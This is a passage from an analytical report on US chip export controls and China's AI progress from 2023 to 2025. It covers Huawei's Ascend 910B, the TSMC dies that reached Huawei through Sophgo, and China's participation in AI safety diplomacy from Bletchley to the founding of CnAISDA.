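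This sounds much less favourable to China than the survey published two months earlier, but the survey had compared older models, largely with GPT-3 and its contemporaries. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had since advanced the frontier.

The article was an argument about American regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned the Senate in May that regulation could slow American companies so much "that China or somebody else makes faster progress". Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur, said that month that the United States was in "a relatively precarious position". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had claimed in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that Chinese developers already faced much stricter rules than American ones, and compared the alarm to the imaginary "missile gap" of the Cold War. But Altman and Wang were worried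 about who would move faster in future, and a large Chinese lag in 2023 could not show who that would be.

Judging by later measurements, "months" was too optimistic about China's lag in 2023, and "two or three years" was probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) also put the early American lead at more than a year. In mid-2024, Huang estimated the lag at 1.5 to two years, but he counted from when OpenAI trained GPT-4 rather than from its release.

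### The chips Chinese companies could still buy

Chinese companies entered 2023 with many A100s bought before the rules. They could also order the A800 and, from March, the H800. They could legally rent restricted chips from American cloud companies too.

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had placed $5 billion of orders with Nvidia. The orders included about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, according to Inquirer Technology's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023). That many A800s can do about as much arithmetic per second as 32,000 H100s. Each company would have received an average of 25,000 A800s, about as many chips as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. At 35% of their peak rate, those chips could do the arithmetic for training GPT-4 in about three months.

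CSIS's estimate of 790,000 A800s and H800s is much higher. That many chips would be equivalent to 250,000 H100s if all were A800s and 790,000 if all were H800s. The estimate may be too high, because the chips would have cost nearly $8 billion even at the A800's reported price of about $10,000, and H800s cost more. But even the smaller reported order was large by 2023 standards.

Demand for chips had jumped worldwide after ChatGPT. Nvidia said that internet companies often order many months ahead (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*), and labs cannot train on chips until they arrive. Researchers in Beijing told Huang in mid-2023 that they could not get enough chips. Some labs were combining old and new Nvidia processors with Huawei chips and even gaming cards. They had to rewrite low-level software to make these chips work together, and the systems crashed every few days.

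### What else held Chinese labs back

The chip rules can explain some of this disruption, but growth in the compute used to train Chinese models had already slowed. Epoch AI tracked the ten largest models by training compute, inside and outside China, and fitted trend lines to the language models among them. In the best fit, Chinese growth slowed in October 2021, a year before the rules. From then until the data end in January 2025, training compute grew 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere. Another plausible fit puts the slowdown in April 2021. Because each trend line could have only one break, the analysis can't rule out a further slowdown caused by the controls.

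Chinese companies started late. They had built large models before ChatGPT, but OpenAI had gone on to train much larger ones and turn them into a popular product. Money was also a problem. Toner, Xiao and Ding describe an economic slowdown and a regulatory campaign against technology companies, which led many start-ups to move abroad. The available computing power was also spread across several companies. By mid-2024, Huang counted four or five Chinese contenders for a GPT-4-level model, each training its own with limited resources.

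Chatbots also needed official approval. Rules in force from January 2023 required providers to "dispel rumors" spread with AI-generated content, and an April draft would have made developers verify the accuracy of their training data. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models couldn't count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. The government did not approve the first eight models for public release until August, and MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes the late start to heavy regulation. Licensing explains the late release of Chinese chatbots better than it explains the models' weaker performance. According to Huang, the rules covered public services, not training inside a lab, and regulators dropped some of the harshest provisions after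 hearing from the industry.

Several Chinese developers built on foreign open models, whose weights anyone can download. Ziya-13B, for example, was adapted from Meta's LLaMA. Relying on these models showed that Chinese labs were behind, but it also helped them catch up, because they didn't have to pay for the original training. The controls may have made open models more attractive. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that scarce computing power and uncertain access to foreign proprietary models raised the value of models that companies could run and adapt themselves.

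### What a fair comparison would need

Measuring the effect of the rules requires an estimate of how good Chinese models would have been in 2023 without them. Comparing China with the United States doesn't provide one, because the two differed in much more than access to chips. Countries that had advanced chips but no leading lab would be a better comparison. The United Arab Emirates could still buy Nvidia's best chips in early 2023, yet Falcon-40B, which an Emirati institute released that May, was trained with less computing power than GPT-3 and scores well below GPT-3.5 on Epoch AI's index. A single case is limited evidence, but it shows that permission to buy chips wasn't enough to reach the frontier.

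The estimate would also need the number of chips that Chinese companies would have bought without the rules. They might have bought more, because they could have ordered H100s without fear of another ban. But they might have bought fewer for a time, because the threat of tighter rules gave them a reason to stockpile. Nvidia's supply was also limited, so more chips for China could have meant fewer for American labs, which would have changed the gap. The slower links of the A800 and H800 took up engineers' time even where they barely reduced computing speed. The 2023 model scores don't show the size of these effects.

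The evidence is consistent with the export controls having a small effect at first and a larger one later. In 2023 they made chips harder to get and wasted engineers' time, but they came too late to cause most of the existing gap and left chips nearly equivalent to the banned ones on sale until October. Huang credits stockpiled American chips with bringing several Chinese labs close to GPT-4's level by mid-2024.

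Stockpiled chips become less adequate as training runs grow. If the largest runs grow 4.8-fold a year, a cluster just big enough for the largest run of 2023 could complete only about a fifth of the largest run of 2024 in the same time, and about a twenty-third of the largest run of 2025. Later evidence suggests that Chinese labs were short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, put American labs' advantage in computing power at ten to a hundred times, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. These figures don't isolate the effect of the controls, because American labs also had far more money to spend.

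## 2022 to 2024: Huawei's Ascend 910B, the first domestic substitute

Chinese labs relying on stockpiled Nvidia chips needed a supplier that Washington could not cut off, and Huawei was the obvious candidate. It had released its Ascend 910 in 2019, a year before Nvidia's A100, and TSMC made the chip until US rules stopped it in 2020. A redesigned version, the 910B, first appears in technical documents from October 2022, the month of the first chip rules, and Huawei probably did not market it until early 2023. In October 2024, news broke that TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, had found a TSMC die inside a 910B, which many analysts had believed was made in China.

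### From the 910 to the 910B

According to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, the original 910 combines a die for calculation, a die for input and output, and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one package. The calculation die has 32 cores, each with a matrix unit that multiplies blocks of numbers and a smaller vector unit for simpler steps on rows of numbers. According to TechInsights, each core performs 4,096 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle at a billion cycles a second, which gives the whole chip about 262 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Huawei's fastest version reached 320 trillion, slightly more than the A100's 312 trillion.

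The most careful comparison of the two generations, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on Huawei's technical documentation for both chips and for more than 20 server products that contain them. CSET found at least four models of the 910B, with 20 to 25 active cores, compared with 30 to 32 in the 910. Each 910B core has two vector units instead of one, probably because one could not keep up with the matrix unit. The fastest 910B peaks at 400 trillion operations a second, 80 trillion more than the fastest 910.

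CSET credits half of that gain to a faster clock and a quarter to the extra vector units. The last quarter came from Huawei including the vector units' operations in the 910B's total, when it had counted only the matrix units' operations for the 910. Counted the same way as the 910B, the 910 would have reached 340 trillion, so the real gain was 60 trillion, or 75% of the advertised one.

The 75% is probably a little low. CSET's formula assigns each 910B core 8,704 operations per cycle. If the matrix unit is the same size as before, it supplies 8,192 of them and the two vector units together supply the other 512. Counting the 910's single vector unit would then have added about 10 trillion to its score instead of 20 trillion, and nearly 90% of the gain would be real. Both estimates use theoretical peaks. CSET did not run programs on the chips, but it expected the 910B's larger on-chip memory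 to bring real performance closer to the peak.

CSET offered two explanations for the missing cores, both assuming that China's SMIC made the chip. SMIC's process might have caused so many defects that Huawei had to disable several cores on every die, or Huawei might have chosen a smaller die to get more chips from each wafer. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* later estimated the 910B's die at 666 mm², compared with 456 mm² for the 910's, which counts against the second explanation.

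### How SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips

A chip factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, then etches the pattern into the material below. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. SMIC's DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and, even when they focus it through water, can't print lines much less than 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. The densest wiring on a 7-nanometre-class chip needs lines about 40 nanometres apart. The EUV machines that SMIC can't buy use 13.5-nanometre light and can print such lines in one exposure.

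With DUV machines, the factory splits a dense pattern across two or more masks. It prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. In a related method, it prints coarse lines, deposits a thin film on both sides of each one, and removes the coarse line, which leaves two fine lines in its place. Only the layers with the finest patterns need these methods.

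Each extra pass adds rounds of coating, etching and cleaning, so the same equipment turns out fewer wafers. Every added step is also another chance for a stray particle to ruin a die. The second pattern must line up with the first to within a few nanometres, or wires will touch or fail to connect. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) says that even one of ASML's older DUV models, the NXT:1980, can make 7-nanometre-class chips, and probably finer ones, if somebody is willing to pay for the low output and yield.

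CSIS estimates that about 80 of the 910B's dies fit on a wafer, and a source told it that about 16 of them, or 20%, worked fully. That implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre under the random-defect formula given earlier. At the same defect density, around 72% of phone-sized dies of 137 mm² would work, close to the 50 to 70% that CSIS reports for SMIC's phone processors. About 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when it moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. If those were A100 dies of 826 mm², TSMC's defect density was less than half of SMIC's, and about 39 of the 80 dies on a 910B wafer would have worked at TSMC's density. SMIC would then have used about two and a half times as much wafer area per working die as TSMC.

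Multiple exposure can't explain all of that difference, because TSMC's first 7-nanometre process also relied on DUV machines. CSIS points to the equipment controls, which left SMIC short of tools for inspecting and measuring wafers, and to SMIC's smaller output, which gave engineers less to learn from. The 20% figure is disputed. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported about 40%, but CSIS's sources rejected that, and CSIS suggested the newspaper's sources might have included chips that worked at reduced performance.

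Low yield also made AI chips a poor use of SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity. Huawei needed the same production lines for its phone processors, which are smaller and yield better. Patel and colleagues say this is why SMIC gave the Ascend only a small share of its output.

### The 910B beside the A100 and H100

Most of the Huawei figures below come from CSET. The link speeds and power figures come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI. The 910B column covers all the models with published specifications.

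| Property | Ascend 910B | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | 280 to 400 | 312 | 989 |
| Memory capacity | 32 or 64 GB | 40 or 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.8 or 1.6 TB/s | 1.6 or 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Links to other chips | 392 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 400 W | 400 W | 700 W |

Blablová and Rahman put the 910B at 376 trillion operations a second, which matches the result of CSET's formula for a chip with 24 cores at 1.8 GHz. The H100 is 2.6 times as fast, which they round to three. Its memory bandwidth and link speed are both a little over twice the 910B's. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example just fits on one H100 but needs two 910Bs, which must exchange results over slower links.

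The same 910B can do about 20% more arithmetic than the A100 for the same power, but its links to other chips are about two thirds as fast. The cheapest model, the 910B4, is behind the A100 on every listed measure except power.

Huawei could partly make up for the shortfall with a lower price. Blablová and Rahman put a 910B at about $16,000 and an H100 at $44,000, so the two chips provide about the same peak arithmetic per dollar. They add that the 910B's slower memory and links make that arithmetic less useful for large modern models. The price is also a poor guide to what the chip cost to make, because the state supports Chinese chip manufacturing.

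### The claims of parity with the A100

In August 2023 Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek, said at a business forum that Huawei's AI chip could now match Nvidia's A100. He did not present test results. iFlytek had been on the US Entity List since 2019, so it could not buy Nvidia's chips and was building its AI models on Huawei's.

In 2024, Wang Tao, chief operating officer of Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng business, told a semiconductor conference in Nanjing that the 910B delivered 80% of the A100's efficiency in training large language models and beat it by 20% "in some other tests". The headline of Williams's article, *Huawei claims its AI chip is faster than Nvidia A100*, reflects only the second result. Wang's reported remarks do not specify the models, the number of chips or the other tests.

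The 20% advantage is almost exactly the ratio of the two chips' peak rates, 376 to 312, so a test made up almost entirely of matrix multiplication could produce it. The 80% figure is harder to interpret because "efficiency" could mean two things. If it meant training speed, the share of its peak rate that the 910B achieved was only about two thirds of the A100's. If it meant that share itself, the two chips would have trained at nearly the same speed. CSET says Huawei's earlier chip, the original 910, had matched the A100 on paper but fell short in practice.

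Customers' behavior suggests that the 910B was usable but unattractive. Blablová and Rahman describe iFlytek's Spark 3.5, from January 2024, as the first language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware. That shows the chips could train a large model, but not how quickly or at what cost. Over 90% of the 130 language models in their data, from 2017 to 2024, were trained on Western chips, partly because Huawei could not have supplied everyone. But software was a problem even for customers who had the chips. Huawei sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to adapt programs written for Nvidia's CUDA, and CSIS cites a Financial Times report that Huawei's own employees found the chips' software "difficult and unstable to use".

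The 910B roughly matched the A100 in peak arithmetic speed, but nobody has published evidence that it was as good for training. By then, Nvidia had also moved on from the A100 to the H100.

### The dies from TSMC

Huawei could not order chips from TSMC after 2020, but they were still available to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not then on the Entity List. Sophgo has ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. A letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and says that TSMC made about $500 million of wafers that Sophgo had ordered as if for its own products.

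Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* doubted that an intermediary could get such a complex design past TSMC. But TSMC was making only the compute die, and Huawei could add the memory and package the chip elsewhere. Sophgo designed AI chips itself, so an order for a large AI die would not by itself have looked unusual.

It should still have raised questions, because a rate of 376 trillion 16-bit operations a second gives a TPP of about 6,000, above the limit of 4,800. From late 2023, TSMC therefore needed an American licence to make the chip for any Chinese company. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made this design for a company with headquarters in China, in a report carried by Claims Journal (2025). RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) accuses TSMC of "lacking basic due diligence".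 TSMC replied that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the investigation.

On 18 October 2024, after the news site The Information reported an American inquiry, TSMC said it was committed to obeying export controls (Taipei Times, 2024). The TechInsights discovery became public within days. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei (Clarke, *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*). Huawei told Bloomberg that the 910B did not exist, although Wang had publicly compared it with the A100 earlier that year.

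TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the Entity List and stopped letting factories take a customer's word for a chip's performance, which the scheme had exploited. The new rule, described in BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025), requires factories to presume that a chip made at 16 nanometres or below is restricted. They can overcome the presumption if a designer approved by the US government vouches for the chip, or if the factory or an approved packaging company checks how many transistors it contains. In November 2026 the government narrowed those exceptions, and TSMC reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments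 to Chinese designers*, 2026).

TSMC has received no public penalty so far. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sales. For $500 million of wafers, the maximum would be $1 billion, the figure Reuters' sources mentioned in April 2025. In August 2026 the House committee still called that fine "potential".

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, while Heim counted nearly 3 million and Patel and colleagues give more than 2.9 million. The higher estimates are consistent with the $500 million figure. At 80 dies per wafer, 3 million good dies need at least 37,500 wafers, which $500 million would buy at about $13,000 each. Because some dies are defective, the same money would have to cover more wafers, so the price of each would be somewhat lower, which is plausible for this process.

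RAND puts the computing power of 3 million dies at about a million H100s, far more than any estimate of smuggled chips at the time. Comparing peak rates gives 1.1 million, assuming every die ended up in a working chip with enough memory. Huawei could not use all the dies at once. Patel and colleagues describe a "die bank" that Huawei drew on through 2024 and 2025, and say Huawei's output would have been much lower without it. They count 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs, while Blablová and Rahman cite reports of only 200,000 910Bs that year.

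Huawei designed the 910B in China, and SMIC made some of the dies, since CSIS's sources reported its yield. But nobody outside the companies knows what share came from SMIC. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights later found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in several samples of the next chip, the 910C. Any claim from these years that a model ran on "entirely domestic" hardware, including the one about Spark 3.5, therefore needs evidence of who made the dies. CSET's description of the 910B as "a true Chinese-made alternative" to the A100 and its interpretation of the missing cores as a sign of trouble at SMIC need the same evidence. Huawei's 2024 shipments are an even weaker guide to Chinese manufacturing, because so many of the dies came from Taiwan.

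## 2023 to early 2025: Bletchley, Geneva and whether lagging made Beijing more willing to discuss safety

While Huawei was looking for ways around the chip rules, Chinese officials began to discuss the dangers of advanced AI with foreign governments. Between October 2023 and February 2025, Beijing published a plan for governing AI, signed an international declaration on AI risk, held one round of talks with Washington, and agreed with it that humans should control nuclear weapons. A group of Chinese institutions also launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, new government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Washington repeatedly tightened its chip controls during this period. Several analysts disagreed about whether being behind would make Beijing more or less willing to discuss safety.

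### Four explanations

A country that is behind in AI may welcome limits on it because they would hold back the leader more. Bill Drexel, a researcher at CNAS, raised this possibility in November 2023, according to Henshall's *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023). Drexel thought that if export controls convinced China's leaders that they could not keep pace, they might push for strict international safety rules to hinder American developers. If so, we would expect Beijing to propose limits on the most advanced models and to lose interest as Chinese companies caught up. Drexel also mentioned a milder motive, that joining the discussion might give China more time.

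A lag could just as well make a government suspicious. Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms-control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. *MAD problem* (2026) explains that the "unequal treaties" China signed in the nineteenth century have left officials wary of deals that might lock them into second place. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing tends to see American proposals to limit any capability as "a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). If distrust is the main influence, we would expect China to race ahead, keep foreign governments away from its models, and become more open to agreements as the gap closes.

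Beijing might also use safety talks to seek relief from the export controls, making its cooperation conditional on chips and withholding it if Washington refused. Drexel reported a general version of this view among American diplomats, who complained that China "chronically subordinates" shared problems to its rivalry with the United States. They were thinking of 2022, when China broke off climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

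The remaining explanation gives the lag little importance. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces China's engagement to a small group of scientists and former officials who worry about catastrophic risks, and to the leadership's wish for a place in international discussions. If this is right, the engagement should have begun before the controls, repeatedly involved the same people, and followed events in Chinese politics and at foreign summits. Domestic politics and international standing could be invoked to explain almost any behaviour, so the explanation is credible only where names and dates support it.

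More than one explanation may be true, since diplomats, regulators and scientists in China want different things. Statements that required no concession from Beijing are consistent with every explanation. The more useful evidence comes from occasions when Beijing had to give something up, or could have asked for something and didn't.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The United States had tightened its chip rules the day before. According to Paul Triolo, a CSIS associate writing in The Wire China, China's internet regulator and science ministry drafted the text. Two agencies are unlikely to have written it overnight, so the text's complaints about technology barriers were probably a response to the 2022 controls.

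The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, claimed equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI. It opposed both "forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It also called for tests graded by risk, for AI that "always remains under human control", and for discussions within the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI.

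Most of this would help weaker countries catch up. The Initiative asks for AI to be available to the public on open-source terms, which would speed up everyone behind the frontier. It does not propose a cap on the size of training runs or a licence for the largest models, either of which a government that wanted to slow the leader might have proposed. The bargaining explanation fits a little better, because Beijing put its complaint about the controls in the same document as its safety proposals, though it did not make one a condition of the other.

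The passage on human control repeats an idea older than the chip rules. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control at all times. Its chair was Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University who later helped found China's AI safety body. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, led work on similar principles in 2019. The idea therefore did not begin as a response to export controls or to a Chinese lag in chatbots, although officials may have had new reasons to promote it in 2023.

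### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Two weeks later the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, near London. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had invited China despite criticism from his predecessor, Liz Truss. China signed the summit's declaration, along with the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries. The signatories warned of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised to cooperate on identifying the risks. Beijing gave up little by signing, because the declaration set no limits on what any country could build.

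China's representative, the vice minister of science and technology Wu Zhaohui, defended the open release of AI models in his speech. He also told delegates that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology". Drexel took this remark as a reference to the chip controls. Both points repeated the Initiative, and neither would have restrained American companies.

On the summit's second day OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other Western companies agreed to let governments, including those of the United States and Britain, test their models. Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit but did not join the agreement. This is some evidence of distrust, since joining would have opened Chinese models to American testers. It is weaker evidence about whether Beijing wanted to slow the leader, because the American companies had accepted testing anyway and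 China could benefit without taking part. Triolo argued that the chip controls were "working strongly against" any attempt to persuade Beijing to let its companies join such schemes.

The organisers' treatment of China may have contributed. They admitted Wu to a ministerial meeting on the second day but left him out of a later session for "like-minded" countries. Baidu was invited but did not attend, which Triolo attributed to a lack of clear guidance from Chinese officials.

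Chinese companies later made safety promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu signed international commitments in which developers agreed to define the level of risk at which they would take protective measures. Two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed in Paris in February 2025. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, accepted a domestic version from an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry. Alibaba and Tencent's willingness to make promises to a Chinese body suggests that the obstacle at Bletchley was foreign access more than safety commitments themselves. Singer and colleagues see the domestic version as an example of foreign ideas spreading in China once a local institution has adapted them.

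Chinese scientists had been more outspoken than their government. In May 2023, several signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A week before Bletchley, Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, co-wrote a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that officials had approved the paper in advance. That would suggest some of them were interested in the subject, but it wouldn't show whether they feared the technology or wanted time to catch up.

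### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, two weeks after Bletchley and agreed that their governments' experts should discuss AI risks. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The table combines the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) with the Chinese account, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*.

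| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Others present | officials from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments | officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |
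| What they asked for or raised | open lines of communication; safe and trustworthy AI; misuse of AI, including by China | the United Nations as the main forum; an objection to American restrictions on Chinese AI |

American officials wanted to compare how the two countries defined "risk" and "safety" and did not expect a joint statement, as Han reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (2024). Before the Geneva meeting, they also ruled out bargaining over chips. One told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

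The Chinese delegation still raised the controls. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to chips. *MAD problem* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips.

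The official accounts are hard to reconcile with a complete refusal. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), as posted on the Chinese government's website, reports that the two sides shared views on AI's risks and how to govern it. The White House also described an exchange on safety and risk management. Sullivan wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting produced no significant results but identified areas of risk that needed more work. Perhaps the Chinese officials spoke generally about risk and declined to go into detail. Beijing has not published a fuller account, and the participants and officials who have described the talks under their own names are American.

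It was also reasonable to bring up chips in a discussion of safety. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) points out that Washington's complaint about Chinese misuse of AI was also part of its case for the controls. The Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules, had officials in the room.

The Geneva talks are still the best evidence from these years that Beijing wanted to bargain, if the account that China set a precondition is right. If the Chinese delegation only complained, distrust explains the meeting equally well, especially since Washington had already said it would not trade. The talks count most heavily against the idea that China wanted limits on AI in order to slow the United States. American officials had come to discuss the danger of losing control of very advanced AI, a field in which American companies were ahead. A government hoping to restrain those companies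 had an obvious opportunity, but attendees said the Chinese delegation showed no interest in it.

These talks also offer little support for the explanation based on China's own scientists. A department that manages relations with the United States led China's delegation, and the listed participants came from ministries and a party office. Yao and Xue were influential at international conferences, but there is no sign that they shaped China's position in its first direct talks with Washington.

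The governments held no second round of talks for two years. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, pointed out this gap in an essay whose title means "China and the US should jointly advance AI safety" (Xiao, 2026, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*). The gap is weak evidence of Chinese reluctance, because Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue and it did not seem very interested.

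### The nuclear statement, November 2024

On 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi met in Lima, Peru. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The same phrase appears in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Neither government's sentence mentions AI, but both are in passages about AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, was more explicit, writing of human control "instead of AI" in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024).

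The two accounts differ a little on the rest. According to the American one, the leaders agreed on the need to address AI risks and improve safety. Beijing's main account refers only to international cooperation and "AI for good for all". *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a second summary that the foreign ministry released a few hours later, includes the language about risk and a promise of prudence in developing military AI.

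The leaders had not been ready to make the statement at Woodside a year earlier. Before that summit, some reports had predicted a "ban" on AI in nuclear weapons control. Zhao thought the two sides "may not be there yet", according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Sullivan writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing would separate China from a partner.

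In Lima, Xi also complained about the chip controls, criticising Washington's policy of "small yard, high fences" (strict controls on a few technologies). He named China's right to development as one of four red lines. The Diplomat's *Biden, Xi Reflect on Evolutions in China-US Relations in Their Final Meeting* (2024) interprets that right as access to advanced technology for industries such as chips and AI. Biden offered no concessions, and Sullivan told reporters that the president had defended the controls and would urge the next administration to keep them, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

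China therefore accepted a statement that Washington wanted without getting relief on chips, even though doing so somewhat hurt its relations with Russia. That is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the bargaining explanation, in which China cooperates on safety only in return for something. A looser version is still consistent with the evidence, because a negotiator may give up something small to keep talks alive. So is the explanation that Beijing distrusts Washington. The statement provides for no inspections and does not limit how capable either country's AI may become, so a government racing to catch up could sign it safely, and it could not have slowed American AI.

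China need not have been behind in AI for any of this to happen. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and neither would gain from a machine launching them by mistake, whichever led in AI. Unofficial contacts may have helped. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua had for years discussed AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the organisers attribute the survival of those talks to "mutual interest, not mutual trust" and say the talks can explore ideas before governments have settled positions. There is no direct evidence that the Lima wording came from the talks. Timing may also have mattered. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and in Lima Xi stressed continuity in relations with the United States. Asked why China had changed its position, Sullivan said that he couldn't speak to its decision-making.

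### China's AI safety body, February 2025

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign safety institutes and said it had government support, though its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

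CnAISDA does much less than its British counterpart, which began with an annual budget of £50 million and had more than 100 staff by 2025. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA, and no sign that it would test Chinese models itself, although some of its members do. Its main task is to represent China abroad, and at the time of their study its website existed only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

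The body's history supports the explanation based on Chinese scientists and China's standing. After Britain and the United States announced their institutes at Bletchley, Chinese experts began to want one of their own. Several said so at a Beijing conference in June 2024. The next month, Yao told a conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" by AI. The same month, the Communist Party's Central Committee set a goal of building an AI safety supervision system, without specifying which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national institute, and a network that included many of them let the government avoid choosing one.

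The scientists and the government probably had different motives. Singer and colleagues think the experts are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. That motive would also explain why the body has an international role and almost no power at home.

Its launch does not fit the bargaining explanation well. China was creating a new channel for cooperation just after Washington had restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 and tightened its rules for chip factories in January 2025. Unlike the 2023 Initiative, the founding document also does not mention export controls.

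One of its proposals comes closer than anything else from these years to a limit on the leading country. The founders wanted the international community to stay informed about the most advanced AI systems and to be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. In early 2025, such supervision would have fallen mostly on American developers, but it would also have affected Chinese companies, many of which let anyone download their models. Fu Ying defended open release in an article about the launch. The English text includes "early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause catastrophe, while the Chinese text mentions only early warning.

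### What Beijing said about its own lag

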